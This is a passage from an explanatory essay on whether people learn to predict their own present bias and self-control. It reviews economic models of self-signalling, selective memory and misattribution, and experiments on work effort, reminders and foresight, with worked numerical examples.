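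If they learn nothing more, they go by the average chance of 52% and start, with an expected gain of 2.17. If a test told them the exact chance, they would start only at 90%, and their expected gain would fall to 2.00, so they are better off not taking it. The test would save them from a hopeless project in the worst case, but in the middle case it would discourage them from a project they want to do.

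Someone less confident should take the test. If the best case were 80%, the average would be 48%, and they would not start without the test. With it, they would start in the best case and have an expected gain of 1.67. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that the value of information first rises with self-confidence, then falls below zero, and returns to zero for people so sure of success that they need no motivation.

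The person in this example knows β and uses ignorance about something else to offset it. In Christensen and Murooka's model, people don't know their own self-control, and a naive person stays ignorant because they wrongly expect to learn soon. That ignorance harms them, judged by their own preferences at the start. They would even pay a small amount to avoid learning, so willingness to pay for ignorance does not show that the ignorance is useful. The one exception in the model is an activity that is pleasant now and harmful later, where not learning about one's self-control can be a way to avoid temptation.

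Not knowing the costs and benefits of an activity can still make it harder to learn β, as in Ali's model when the costs are unknown. A person who avoids information about the activity to stay motivated may therefore remain unsure of their self-control as a side effect.

People also avoid information for reasons that don't benefit their later selves. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment in which 58% of participants chose to ignore free information about the calories in their restaurant-style meals. As a result, those at risk consumed significantly more. The paper's explanation is that not knowing lets people indulge without guilt. This is evidence that people avoid unwelcome facts about food, but it doesn't show whether they avoid facts about their own self-control.

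### Personal rules

Many people try to control themselves with private rules, such as jogging twice a week or smoking only after meals. Nobody enforces these rules, so it is unclear why people would keep one they would rather break. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, argue that people keep them to protect their reputation with themselves. People are unsure how much willpower they have, and they remember what they did better than how they felt at the time. If they skip a run today, they will later take it as evidence of weak willpower and expect to skip more runs. The fear of setting this precedent gives them a reason to go.

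This changes what people can learn from their past behaviour. Ali's Doer ignores how its choices affect the Planner's beliefs, so attendance reflects its self-control without distortion. But if people resist temptation partly to keep a good opinion of themselves, someone with weak self-control who follows a rule may behave much like someone with strong self-control. Their record then predicts how they will behave while they trust the rule, but it is a poor guide to β.

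Bénabou and Tirole also find that people with the same preferences show more self-control if they have more faith in their willpower. Someone who learned for certain that their willpower was weak would have no reputation with themselves left to protect. External controls can also weaken this faith, because people who have been forced to behave well have had less chance to learn to trust themselves. Rules can do harm too, because people with low self-confidence may treat every small decision as a test. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain compulsive work, miserliness and anorexia.

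Rules of this kind are common. Bénabou and Tirole cite a survey of clients of TIAA-CREF, an American pension provider, in which 37% set themselves a detailed budget. Of these, 45% said that their spending would otherwise rise a great deal. It is less clear whether self-reputation makes people keep to their budgets. In 2004 Bénabou and Tirole knew of no direct test, though they cited an experiment on the closely related idea that people resist temptation because giving in once would lead them to give in again.

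### Failures that are hard to miss

An obvious objection to the idea that people postpone learning is that they see their own failures whether they want to or not. Someone who has not filed their tax return knows it without making any effort to find out. In Christensen and Murooka's model, an unbiased person always learns at the first opportunity, so anyone who has let one period pass without learning has proof that they are biased. The model assumes that people don't draw this inference, or the simpler one that if they want to put things off today, they will probably want to tomorrow.

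Christensen and Murooka reply that changing one's view of oneself takes thought. A person has to look back over similar occasions and draw a conclusion, and they argue that people postpone this step. The distinction between noticing a failure and drawing a conclusion from it is reasonable. For example, an unfinished tax return could be due to a busy month, a missing document or present bias, and working out which takes some effort.

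The reply is more convincing for rare tasks than for frequent ones. Someone who files one tax return a year has few cases to compare and long gaps in which to forget them, whereas someone who plans five gym visits a week and makes three can see the shortfall every week. The model does not directly cover habits like going to the gym, because the person in it can complete only one job. Christensen and Murooka say it helps explain why people repeatedly procrastinate in similar situations, but this extends the result and requires people to start each new job with the same optimistic belief.

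Experiments on learning may miss this kind of postponement. The participants who learned well in *Learning about One's Self* had to forecast their behaviour. Being asked for a forecast prompts people to reflect, and people are seldom asked outside a laboratory. A better test would be to remind some people of their past behaviour, leave others alone, and compare their forecasts. If reminders made forecasts more accurate, people must have been failing to use evidence they already had.

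### Forgetting the bad days

Bénabou and Tirole accept that people receive bad news about themselves whether they look for it or not, but think it matters more what people do with it afterwards. In their model of memory, a person can raise or lower the probability of remembering something, at a cost. They might dwell on praise, avoid places that remind them of a failure, or look for reasons to dismiss a critic. People with present bias have a motive to do this, because remembering their failures may lead them to give up too easily.

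Bénabou and Tirole also assume that people know their memory is selective. Selective memory leads to lasting optimism only if people underestimate how selective it is. The gym-goer who forgets half of the days they skipped will overestimate their attendance if they take their memories at face value. But if they know they forget half, they can double the number of skipped days they remember and get the correct figure of 48%.

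Even people who correct accurately for their tendency to forget bad news can't fully trust their good memories, so someone with an excellent record may doubt it. Bénabou and Tirole quote Darwin, who noted down at once any fact that went against his conclusions, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. A gym's attendance log serves the same purpose as Darwin's notes, provided that the person looks at it.

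The psychological research that Bénabou and Tirole review supports the idea that memory is selective. People tend to recall their successes more than their failures, and to remember their past performance as better than it was. In one experiment, participants asked to behave in a self-deprecating way later reported lower self-esteem, and those asked to present themselves favourably reported higher. Rehearsing good or bad facts about themselves may have made those facts easier to recall.

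This evidence is about ability, performance and self-image, and applying it to self-control is an extrapolation. People may care less about seeming disciplined than about seeming clever, and so have less reason to forget a skipped workout than a bad test result. In Bénabou and Tirole's theory of personal rules, people also restrain themselves more when they are more likely to remember their lapses. A person therefore gains from expecting to remember a lapse, even though they may gain from forgetting it once it has happened. Arranging in advance to keep a written record would make the lapse harder to forget.

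## The case that people learn to predict their behaviour but not its cause

A written record of what a person did seldom shows why they did it. A gym's log lists the days someone skipped, but not whether they were ill, busy or unwilling to go. Heidhues and colleagues base their model on this problem. The person in it remembers every past action, learns from the record by Bayes' rule and ends up predicting their own behaviour perfectly. They never discover their present bias, and the false explanations they find for their behaviour often make it worse.

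### What the person remembers and what they are sure of

Suppose a student decides each week how many hours to spend on video games. Part of their enjoyment is lasting, such as how much they like games in general, and part changes from week to week with new releases or which friends are online. Their lasting enjoyment is m, and s is their impression in a particular week, which varies around m. They value the first hour at l·m + (1 − l)·s, where l is the weight on lasting enjoyment. The weight l is high when a week's impressions are a poor guide, so the student relies mainly on their general view of gaming.

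Each further hour is worth 1 less than the one before, which economists call quadratic utility. Every hour also causes κ of later harm, such as lost study time. The student plays until another hour is worth less than β times that harm.

The student knows κ but has to learn m, and two things make this harder. The student remembers how long they played but forgets the week's impression s and how much they enjoyed themselves. They are also certain that they weigh later harm by β̂, when they actually weigh it by β. They otherwise reason correctly, and their initial beliefs about m are accurate.

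### Where the belief settles

Let m̂ be the student's current belief about their lasting enjoyment. The hours they actually play are

a = l·m̂ + (1 − l)·s − βκ.

Looking back, they think they followed the same rule with β̂ in place of β. To make sense of the hours they remember, they have to infer a different impression, s̃:

a = l·m̂ + (1 − l)·s̃ − β̂κ.

Both equations describe the same number of hours, so s̃ = s + (β̂ − β)κ/(1 − l). Every week looks better in retrospect than it was, and by the same amount. Over many weeks the inferred impressions average m plus this amount, and the student's belief settles at

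m̂ = m + (β̂ − β)κ/(1 − l).

Heidhues and colleagues call this kind of belief a self-observation equilibrium. A person who acts on the belief, and then explains their actions through their mistaken view of themselves, finds that the same belief is still the best explanation, so they see no reason to change it. The model has only one such belief, and the paper proves that the person reaches it with probability 1.

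Suppose m is 10, κ is 10, l is 0.5, β is 0.7 and β̂ is 0.9. The present bias the student doesn't know about adds (0.9 − 0.7) × 10 = 2 hours to their playing time. They attribute the extra hours to good weeks, but a one-point rise in s adds only half an hour of play. To explain two hours, they have to believe the weeks were 4 points better than they were, so their belief about m settles at 14.

| | Hours in an average week |
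|---|---|
| Wants, in advance | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Would play with a correct belief about m | 10 − 0.7 × 10 = 3 |
| Plays in the long run | 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = 5 |
| Forecasts in the long run | 14 − 0.9 × 10 = 5 |

The forecast is exactly right, although both numbers behind it, 14 and 0.9, are wrong. The student also plays two hours more than the 3 they would choose, even with their present bias, if they knew their true enjoyment. The weekly loss is half the square of the hours played beyond what the student wants in advance, so the false belief about enjoyment raises it from 4.5 to 12.5.

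The student's belief about m and their hours of play depend heavily on l. If l were 0.2, they would believe that m was 12.5 and play for 3.5 hours. If l were 0.8, they would believe it was 20 and play for 11 hours. The gym example at the start resembles the case in which l is zero, because the person felt each day's cost directly and a wrong idea of typical costs did not change their attendance. The false belief causes further harm only when people use it to decide what to do, and Heidhues and colleagues do not estimate how often this happens.

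### A habit that grows without being addictive

The student's belief takes time to reach 14. Suppose they are right about m on average at first, but their uncertainty about it is as large as the week-to-week variation. The formulas in the paper's appendix then imply the following averages.

| Week | Forecast just before the week | Hours played |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
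| 50 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

The student's forecast comes to match their behaviour, even as the behaviour gets worse. At first they expected to play for one hour in each of these weeks, so they did not foresee the increase.

Heidhues and colleagues point out that this looks like addiction, even though in their model playing does not make games more enjoyable. Past consumption raises present consumption only because the student treats it as evidence that they like gaming. Heidhues and colleagues offer this as one explanation of compulsive gambling, shopping and gaming, which involve no addictive substance. It would also explain why people form such habits less often with beneficial activities. Someone who exercises less than they expected concludes that exercise is unpleasant and does even less of it.

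### Other false explanations

If a person is instead unsure how harmful the activity is, the same reasoning leads them to underestimate the harm. With the values of β, β̂ and l above, they come to believe that the lasting part of the harm is about 60% of its true size, and they act like someone who knows the true harm but has a β of about 0.54. For beneficial activities, they underestimate the benefit. An earlier version of the paper by Heidhues and colleagues applies this to exercise, where a person may explain their low attendance by underrating the benefits or overrating the costs.

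These beliefs need not be comforting. A smoker may still believe that smoking is harmful and decide that quitting would be harmful too. Theories in which people believe whatever makes them feel better do not predict this.

If people differ in how naive they are, the model also predicts that those who believe one excuse for their behaviour will be more likely to believe other, unrelated ones. The most naive smokers should be the most likely to think both that smoking helps them concentrate and that other activities are just as risky. In surveys that Heidhues and colleagues cite, smokers are more likely than ex-smokers to hold beliefs of both kinds, and people who hold one tend to hold the other. This is weak support, because a general wish to defend one's habits would produce the same correlation even if nobody had misread their own past behaviour.

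### Apparent sophistication

After a year or so, the student's forecasts would match their behaviour, so they would pass for sophisticated.

Other common measures would not expose the error either. If an economist also asked the student in advance how much they would value playing slightly less, the student would say 1 per hour, because they think that at 5 hours another hour of gaming is worth 14 − 5 = 9 and costs 10. The true value is 5 per hour, because the extra hour is worth only 10 − 5 = 5.

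If the economist knows κ and assumes that people know how much they enjoy things, the answers are all consistent. The forecast is accurate, so the economist infers that β equals β̂, and an answer of 1 implies that β̂ is 0.9. The economist concludes that the student is sophisticated, has mild present bias and loves games. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, in their model, an economist who studies new players gets both β and β̂ right, but one who studies experienced players always reaches the same conclusions about them as they have reached about themselves.

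The two kinds of learning therefore produce different patterns in the data. If people learn about themselves correctly, as they do in Ali's model when they keep getting evidence, their β̂ falls from 0.9 towards 0.7. If they misread themselves, β̂ stays at 0.9 and the measured β appears to rise to 0.9. Heidhues and colleagues argue that data on payday borrowers look more like the second pattern.

The economist would make the same mistake when predicting other choices, such as whether the student will overspend on a console, by assuming a β of 0.9 when the student's β is 0.7.

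### What happens when something changes

The student's forecasts are right only while conditions stay the same. Suppose they learn that gaming does more damage to their grades than they had thought, so that κ rises from 10 to 12. They expect to cut their playing time by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 hours, to 3.2, but actually cut it by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 hours, to 3.6. They explain the smaller cut by deciding that gaming must be even more enjoyable than they thought. Their belief about m rises to 14.8 and their playing time goes back up to 4 hours, so the lasting cut is only 1 hour. With l at 0.8, they would end up playing slightly more than before they learned about the extra damage.

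A researcher can use this to detect apparent sophistication. In this version of the model, the expected cut divided by the actual cut, 1.8 ÷ 1.4, equals β̂ ÷ β. Heidhues and colleagues warn that this equality is not exact in general, so it is safer to treat an overestimated response as a sign of naivety than to use it to measure how naive someone is.

Changes in the present rewards of an activity have a similar effect. In one of the paper's examples, an employee smokes heavily during a stressful project. They correctly predict that they will keep smoking until it ends, but overestimate how much they will cut back afterwards, partly because they exaggerate how much smoking relieves stress. A naive person in the standard model would expect to smoke less from tomorrow, even if the project continued.

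There is little evidence on the rebound after bad news. Heidhues and colleagues found no direct test, but they compare two estimates of the value that smokers put on their own lives. Estimates based on smokers' long-run responses to health information range from $0.46 million to $2.44 million, while the estimate based on the pay they accept for risky jobs is $7.32 million. A rebound would explain why health information seems to have so little effect. But the figures come from different kinds of decisions and from studies more than twenty years apart, so the gap could have many other causes.

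Research on prices is a problem for the theory. Studies of addiction tend to find that people respond more to a price change in the long run than in the short run. The model predicts the opposite if smokers treat payments as a later cost and remember past prices when they interpret their own behaviour. The paper acknowledges this. The model can accommodate the finding if smokers don't fully allow for past prices, but nobody has shown that this is the case.

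The original misprediction returns in a new setting. If the student gives up gaming for a new hobby, with its own unknown m, they again forecast 1 hour and spend 3. Someone who had learned their β would use it to forecast time on the new hobby too. In the model, a dieter can find one diet after another too hard and still expect the next one to work.

### How much to do and when to do it

The student's false belief adds to their overplaying because a high m is a reason to play more every week, just as a good week is a reason to play more that week. Heidhues and colleagues prove that in all problems of this type, which they call equi-directional, a mistaken view of one's motives makes behaviour worse. Someone who does more than they expected has to find reasons for doing more, and those reasons encourage them to do more still. The result doesn't depend on present bias, and would also hold for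 a person who wished they were less patient.

A false belief can help in decisions about when to act. Suppose the student must write an essay, can divide the work between this week and next, and is unsure how busy they usually are. Being busy this week is a reason to leave work until later, but being busy in general is a reason to do it now, because next week will probably be no better.

A student with present bias leaves too much work for later. Looking back, they conclude that they must have been very busy, and come to believe that they usually are. An average week then seems quiet, so they work on their essay instead of putting it off. In the simplest case, a student whose true β is 0.7 but who believes it is 0.9 (β̂) overvalues next week's free time by a factor of β̂/β, or 1.29. Since 0.7 × 1.29 = 0.9, they behave as if their β really were 0.9. A fully naive student, who believes their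 β is 1, would behave as if they had no present bias.

This result depends on how strongly the student's plans respond to how busy they expect to be. If the plans responded more strongly, for instance in proportion to the square of that factor, the effective weight on next week would be 1.16 and the student would do too much of the work early. The paper shows that the harm from overshooting has no upper limit. Forecasts are still accurate in all these cases, so we can't tell from accurate forecasts whether the person is doing well.

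Gym visits fit the first pattern, because people can rarely make up for a month of missed exercise. A tax return is closer to the second, because people have to complete it sooner or later.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is that β̂ never changes. Heidhues and colleagues call this a simplification and accept that people do update such beliefs. They suggest that optimism could survive because people respond more to good news about themselves than to bad. They cite an experiment by Fedyk in which the average participant understood other people's present bias almost perfectly but was completely naive about their own. This suggests that people can know about present bias in general and still not apply it to themselves.

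This premise is harder to defend when people face a series of new settings than when they face a single stable one. In a stable setting, the student's explanation fits the evidence perfectly, so they have no reason to doubt it. To explain ten disappointing diets in the same way, a dieter would have to believe that all ten were harder than average. If half of all diets are harder than average, the chance of that is about one in a thousand, so a dieter with any doubt about β̂ would begin to suspect their own present bias.

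People could also conclude that diets in general are harder than they had thought. They would then stop being over-optimistic at the start of each new diet, even though β̂ had not changed. The model rules this out by assuming that people already know what the range of possible settings is like. The prediction that the error restarts in every new setting therefore depends on people failing to generalise about their circumstances as well as about themselves.

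The second premise is that people forget their reasons. A student who remembered each week's impression would learn that m is 10, even with the wrong β̂. They would then go on forecasting 1 hour and playing for 3, so a diary of reasons would improve their behaviour but not correct their forecasts. In the model, the student sees no point in keeping a diary if it takes any effort, because they think they can work out their reasons from their actions.

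Heidhues and colleagues offer a variant that avoids the seemingly odd assumption that someone could forget how much they enjoyed a whole year of gaming. In this variant, people feel a pull towards another hour but can never tell how much of it comes from enjoyment and how much from giving too little weight to later harm. Remembering the pull would not help, because even while they feel it, it always fits their flattering view of themselves. Some psychologists have long argued that people explain their own behaviour with ready-made theories because they cannot observe its causes.

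There is evidence that people confuse passing conditions with lasting ones. In one experiment the paper cites, participants who were thirstier when they first tried a drink wanted it more on later occasions. In field data, people who visited an amusement park in good weather were more likely to return. But the model depends on people drawing conclusions from their own past choices, which they weren't doing in either case.

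Experiments on ability come closer to testing the mechanism. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack had already studied people who are certain of an inflated view of their own ability, in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018). In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, Goette and Kozakiewicz (2018) report results that support that theory: overconfident participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs about outside conditions. UniDistance's *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence* describes a large experiment in a simulated labour market, where pay depended on both ability and the returns to effort. Overconfident participants blamed poor early results on low returns and cut their effort. These results make the theory plausible for present bias but do not confirm it, because people may protect their opinion of their abilities more strongly than their opinion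 of their self-control.

The third premise is that people remember their actions without bias. Heidhues and colleagues limit their claims to people who do, or who receive reminders of their record. If the gym-goer attends 48% of the time but forgets half of their skipped days, they remember attending 65% of the time. They need to adjust their view of exercise only slightly to explain that figure, and they keep forecasting 65%. Forecasts that stay wrong for years in an unchanged setting would therefore point to forgetting, or to a failure to reflect, more than to misattribution.

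### Blaming circumstances and then changing them

People can also change their circumstances, which might undo the error. *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation* (Hestermann and Le Yaouanq, 2019) studies someone whose success depends partly on themselves and partly on their surroundings, and who is unsure about both. The paper is mainly about ability, but it also applies its argument to self-control.

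A person trying not to smoke may have strong or weak self-control and may work in a calm or a stressful job. Suppose half of all jobs are calm and the chances of getting through a day without a cigarette are as follows.

| | Calm job | Stressful job |
|---|---|---|
| Strong self-control | 80% | 50% |
| Weak self-control | 50% | 30% |

A person with weak self-control in a calm job succeeds on 50% of days. If they start 90% sure that their self-control is strong, they conclude that the job is probably stressful. More days in the same job will never correct them, as with the unknown exercise costs in Ali's model. They correctly forecast a 50% success rate and remain 90% sure that their self-control is strong. So far this matches the result in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, even though this person has some doubt about their self-control.

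Their mistake also leads them to change jobs, because they expect to succeed on about 62% of days in another one. Sooner or later they try a stressful job and succeed on only 30% of days, a lower rate than a strong person would have in any job. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq prove that people like this eventually settle in good surroundings, with beliefs realistic enough to keep them there. If outside events regularly force people into new surroundings, their overconfidence disappears completely.

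Pessimists can get stuck in a stressful job. Someone with strong self-control who is only 30% sure of it also succeeds on 50% of days there. They think the job is probably calm and expect to do slightly worse elsewhere, so they stay and never reach 80%. These pessimists stop learning because they never change jobs, whereas Ali's stop because they commit themselves. The published version, *Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases* (Hestermann and Le Yaouanq, 2021), keeps the argument that dissatisfaction leads overconfident people to try new surroundings and revise their opinion of themselves.

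People correct their view of themselves only if they start with some doubt about it. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq note that someone completely certain of a false, flattering self-view would go on changing their surroundings forever. Heidhues and colleagues assume this certainty, so the two theories agree about stable settings but disagree about whether people learn anything from a long series of different ones. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq say their result makes it more puzzling that naivety persists in the field.

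Misattribution that makes a harmful activity look better than it is should last longer than misattribution that makes a useful one look worse. Someone who decides that their gym sessions are unusually tiring has a reason to try swimming, and may learn something from failing at that too. The gaming student puts their playing down to the games being fun, and so has no reason to look for a different hobby.

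In Goette and Kozakiewicz's experiment, letting overconfident participants experiment and gather more information did not correct their beliefs and in some cases made those beliefs less accurate.

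## Whether predictions improve with repetition in work experiments

Experiments in which people do dull work for pay address the question more directly than experiments on ability, because researchers can observe what participants want in advance, what they forecast and what they then do. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, participants chose transcription tasks over seven weeks and understood only 9–18% of their present bias. In *Learning about One's Self*, participants revised their forecasts about as far as Bayes' rule prescribes after a single session of work. These results conflict less than they seem to, because people can get better at forecasting their own behaviour while the group stays just as optimistic on average.

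### One session of work as evidence

For *Learning about One's Self*, two economists in Munich followed 187 people for three weeks in 2018. Participants first practised two tasks in a laboratory, dragging sliders to set positions and counting the zeros in tables of ones and zeros. On two later dates, about a week apart, they could log on and complete up to 40 screens, each taking three to four minutes. The first five screens paid €5 in total, the next five €4, and so on down to 10 cents for the last five. The first 20 screens therefore paid €14 for a little over an hour's work, and the other 20 added only €3.10. The economists counted 20 screens or more as high effort.

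A few days before each work date, participants chose how many screens to commit to. Each choice had a 5% chance of becoming binding, and anyone bound by it earned nothing for that session unless they completed exactly that number. The economists excluded the 19 people whose choices became binding from the analysis. The other 168 stated the probability that they would reach high effort, under a payment rule that made honest answers the most profitable.

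| | First work date | Second work date |
|---|---|---|
| Committed in advance to high effort | 70.2% | 58.3% |
| Average forecast a few days before | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Reached high effort | 53.6% | 43.5% |

More participants committed to high effort than delivered it, which is a sign of present bias. Their forecasts fell between the two, so they were partially naive. Both times, the forecast for the coming session was about 10 percentage points too high, so judging by this table alone, participants seem to have learned nothing.

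The learning doesn't show in the table because effort fell between the two dates. Before the first date, participants put their chance of high effort on the second date at 61.4%, about 18 points too high. After working once, they lowered that forecast to 53.7%, which removed more than two fifths of the error.

Individual forecasts improved more than the average forecast did. The mean distance between a person's forecast for the second date and what they did (counted as 100% or 0%) fell from 31.7 to 18.4 points. Most people who had done little the first time now expected to do little again, and they were usually right.

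### How much they should have learned

To judge whether participants revised their forecasts enough, the economists needed to know how well effort in one session predicts effort in the next. Of those who reached high effort at the first date, 73.3% also reached it at the second, compared with 9% of the rest. High effort at the first date was about 3.6 times as common among people who reached high effort at the second as among people who didn't, while low effort at the first date was about an eighth as common.

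Bayes' rule multiplies a person's odds by these ratios. The average starting forecast of 61.4% is odds of 1.59 to 1, which should rise to about 5.7 to 1, or 85%, after high effort and fall to about 0.2 to 1, or 17%, after low effort. Participants' revised forecasts averaged 83.6% and 19.2%, respectively, and neither differs from the Bayesian prediction by more than chance could explain.

Both groups were still about 10 points too optimistic, as they would have been even with perfect updating. Their starting odds were about twice the correct odds, and perfect updating multiplies both by the same ratio, so theirs would stay about twice as high. The error in percentage points becomes small only when the evidence has pushed a forecast close to 0 or 100%, where doubling the odds changes the probability little. The economists expect that forecasts would soon approach the truth over further sessions,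 but they could not test this with only two work dates.

The match with the benchmark is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because the benchmark starts everyone at 61.4% and participants did not all start there. In the 152 cases where the economists could make the comparison, those who went on to do little at the first date had forecast 37.3% for the second, and those who went on to do a lot had forecast 79.4%. The first group ended at 17.8%, close to the benchmark, but their forecast fell less than half as far as the benchmark implies because they already knew something about themselves. How far it should have fallen depends on how much their behavior in the first session surprised them, which the experiment does not measure. The economists compare averages on purpose, because individuals may learn other things between sessions, such as that they will be ill next week.

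The other 16 participants had assigned zero probability to what they then did. Eleven of them had ruled out low effort at the first date and then put in low effort. They resemble O'Donoghue and Rabin's partially naive person, who is certain of a wrong belief.

People can also use forecasts as promises, like the gym-goer who answers "yes" to make themselves go. To test for this, the economists waited until participants had stated a forecast before revealing whether it would count for payment. If participants had been using forecasts to bind themselves, those whose forecasts counted should have worked more. They did 1.7 screens more at the first date and 0.3 fewer at the second, and neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The first estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. But *Learning about One's Self* also reports that Fedyk's experiment and the transcription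 experiment varied the reward for accurate forecasts and found no sign that people used forecasts as promises.

### Expecting to learn very little

Participants made their first forecasts by dividing 100 points among the four combinations of high and low effort at the two dates, so their answers show how much they expected the first session to change their forecast for the second. Among those who put in low effort at the first date, these answers implied that the forecast of high effort at the second date should fall from 37.3% to 29.6%. It actually fell to 17.8%. Among those who put in high effort, forecasts rose by a few points, roughly as their first answers had implied.

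The economists also measured learning by the chance of winning the prize for forecasting. Forecasting after the first session instead of before it raised this chance by 4.8 points, about eight times the 0.6-point gain that participants' first answers implied they expected.

Some of this gap could come from the format of the question. Dividing points among four combinations is awkward, and someone who filled in the table carelessly might treat the two dates as unrelated. Their answers would then look the same as those of someone who doesn't expect to learn.

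If the gap is real, people will experiment too little. Someone who expects to go to the gym often has reason to pay per visit before buying an annual membership only if they also expect to find out soon whether they are right. In Ali's exercise example, a patient Planner who does not expect to learn would sign the contract as early as an impatient one, and would run the same risk of staying under it permanently.

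Bénabou and Tirole's personal rules would also work less well, because they depend on people taking a lapse today as a sign of future lapses. The Munich participants saw little connection between their behaviour on the two dates, although the connection was strong.

### A different task at the second date

Of the 168 participants, 80 switched from sliders to counting zeros at the second date. Effort on the sliders predicted later effort on the sliders better than it predicted effort at counting. A good first session should have multiplied the odds of another good one by 2.8 for those who switched and by 5.1 for those who did not. Forecasts were about equally close to the benchmark in both groups.

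This counts against Heidhues and colleagues' prediction that people begin each new setting with the same optimism. But the test is mild, because the two tasks are similarly tedious, the pay was the same, and everyone had practised both beforehand. A dieter who switches diets usually knows much less about how hard the new one will be. Participants also gave their second forecast only two days after working, so they had little time to forget. The economists who ran the experiment say that misattribution in richer settings and poor recall over longer gaps could still explain lasting naivety.

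### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The Munich table gives a rough equivalent of the 9–18% from the transcription experiment. Before the first date, the share of participants who committed to high effort was 16.6 points above the share who delivered it, and participants on average predicted 6.3 of those points, or 38%. Before the second date, they predicted 4.6 of 14.8 points, or 31%. These shares depend on small gaps, so the fall from 38% to 31% means little. The Munich participants still foresaw more of their bias than the transcription participants did, but there is no sign that they foresaw more of it after working than before.

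In Munich, participants got better at predicting whether they themselves would reach 20 screens. If the transcription participants made the same kind of progress, an average such as 9–18% would not show it. A single figure for a whole experiment also can't show whether participants stayed equally naive or slowly improved over the seven weeks.

The form of the forecast may also matter. *Learning about One's Self* suggests that its participants may have seemed less naive because they stated probabilities, whereas the transcription participants predicted a number of tasks. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that they will do 40 tasks and a 30% chance that they will do only 10. Asked for a single number, they may give the more likely one, 40. If a bad week lowers the 70% to 55%, they will still answer 40, and the forecast won't show that they have learned something.

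Making more decisions does not necessarily make it easier for people to notice their present bias. Someone who plans 40 tasks and does 10–12% fewer does about 35 or 36, a shortfall that is easy to miss when wages also vary from one choice to the next. The Munich participants forecast only whether they would cross a single threshold, so a wrong forecast would have been easier to notice.

The two groups also differed in when they chose how much work to do. Transcription participants fixed the amount at the start of a session, while Munich participants could stop after any screen. Munich participants therefore had to predict how tired they would become as well as how reluctant they would be to start, and the first session gave them experience of both.

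Participants in the transcription experiment seemed to respond to experience in one way: they wanted 4–12% fewer tasks when asked right after working than when asked before. *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* interprets this as projection bias, the tendency to expect one's future feelings to resemble one's present ones. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, point out that the result would also fit people who start out too optimistic about the work and correct themselves as they do it. Checking whether the effect lasts until the next session could separate the two explanations, because tiredness should wear off by then, while a corrected belief should remain.

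### Showing people their own record

If people postpone thinking about their past behaviour, as Christensen and Murooka suppose, a reminder should help them. Breig and colleagues ran a two-week experiment of this kind. Each week, participants decided in the morning how to split a set of tasks between later that day and two days later. They could change the split that evening, and the researchers counted moving work to the later day as procrastination. Participants also predicted their bedtimes, and on average they went to bed later than planned.

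At the start of the second week, some participants received a neutral summary of how much work they had put off and how accurate their bedtime predictions had been. Among people who had put work off in the first week, those who saw the summary put off much less in the second week than those who did not see it. They were also more willing to commit to their morning choice, and their bedtime predictions became more accurate, especially if their earlier predictions had been far off.

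The summary contained only facts about the participants' own behaviour a few days earlier, so they had evidently forgotten this evidence or not made full use of it. A smaller bedtime error does not prove that they became better forecasters. The error shrinks if someone predicts a later bedtime, but also if they go to bed when they predicted, and seeing a list of their failures may encourage the second. The researchers checked whether participants were trying to please them and found no evidence of it. They attribute part of the change to people forming a more realistic idea of how busy they would be, which is different from learning about β.

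Koepcke (2022), in *Choice Misprediction*, registered a more direct test that extends the transcription experiment to five sessions and compares the forecasts from each session with the choices in the next. From the third session on, participants see how accurate their own forecasts or everyone's have been and try to explain the errors. The sentences they transcribe vary in length, which helps distinguish misjudging the work from misjudging how they would respond to it. The registration, last updated in December 2022, includes no results.

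### Knowing one's choices without using them

People may fail to anticipate their own choice even when they have just made the same one many times. Chakraborty and Kendall (2022), in *Noisy Foresight*, tested this with small investments. Every payment came at the same time, so present bias could not affect the choices, and the experiment tests only whether people take their own later choices into account.

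Participants began each problem with one dollar and chose how much to withdraw at a known return and how much to leave invested. They then learned whether the investment had done well or badly, and could accept that return or take a fixed fallback.

In one problem, a dollar withdrawn at the start paid $1.50. A dollar left invested was equally likely to earn $2.20 or a bad return, which could be turned down for a fallback of $1. Nobody should accept less than $1, so it doesn't matter whether the bad return is 70 cents or nothing. The invested dollar is worth 0.5 × 2.20 + 0.5 × 1 = $1.60 on average. Someone who expected to be stuck with a bad return of nothing would value it at only $1.10 and withdraw.

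Chakraborty and Kendall gave 249 people 20 problems of this kind and excluded the roughly 15% who repeatedly accepted the worse payment. The remaining 214 rarely made a mistake in the second step, yet about 60% of them invested less when the bad return was lower, as if they might accept that return. Practice did not help. The average change in investment from one problem to the next was almost exactly zero, and only about 3% of participants improved significantly, roughly what chance would produce. In the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions*, Kendall suggests that people think forwards in time and do not consider how tomorrow's choice affects today's.

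Low stakes may explain some of this, because investing the whole dollar in the problem above earns only 10 cents more on average than withdrawing it. But participants also reacted to the irrelevant return in problems where withdrawing paid $1 and the investment, with the fallback, always paid at least that much.

Participants were too pessimistic about their later selves, which is the opposite of naivety about present bias. In the model that best fits the choices, people expect their later selves to make errors, especially when the options pay similar amounts, but they almost always chose correctly when the time came. Neither a bias towards flattering beliefs nor forgetting one's failures can explain this pessimism.

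Unlike the participants in the work experiments, these people never had to forecast anything, and Chakraborty and Kendall inferred their expectations from how much they invested. If asked, most of them would probably have said correctly that they would take a dollar over nothing. They seem to have had trouble using that knowledge when making an earlier decision. If the same is true of present bias, a gym-goer could correctly report that they go on 48% of days and still buy an annual membership that pays off only for someone who goes on 72%.

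## Whether predictions improve in exercise, saving and other everyday choices

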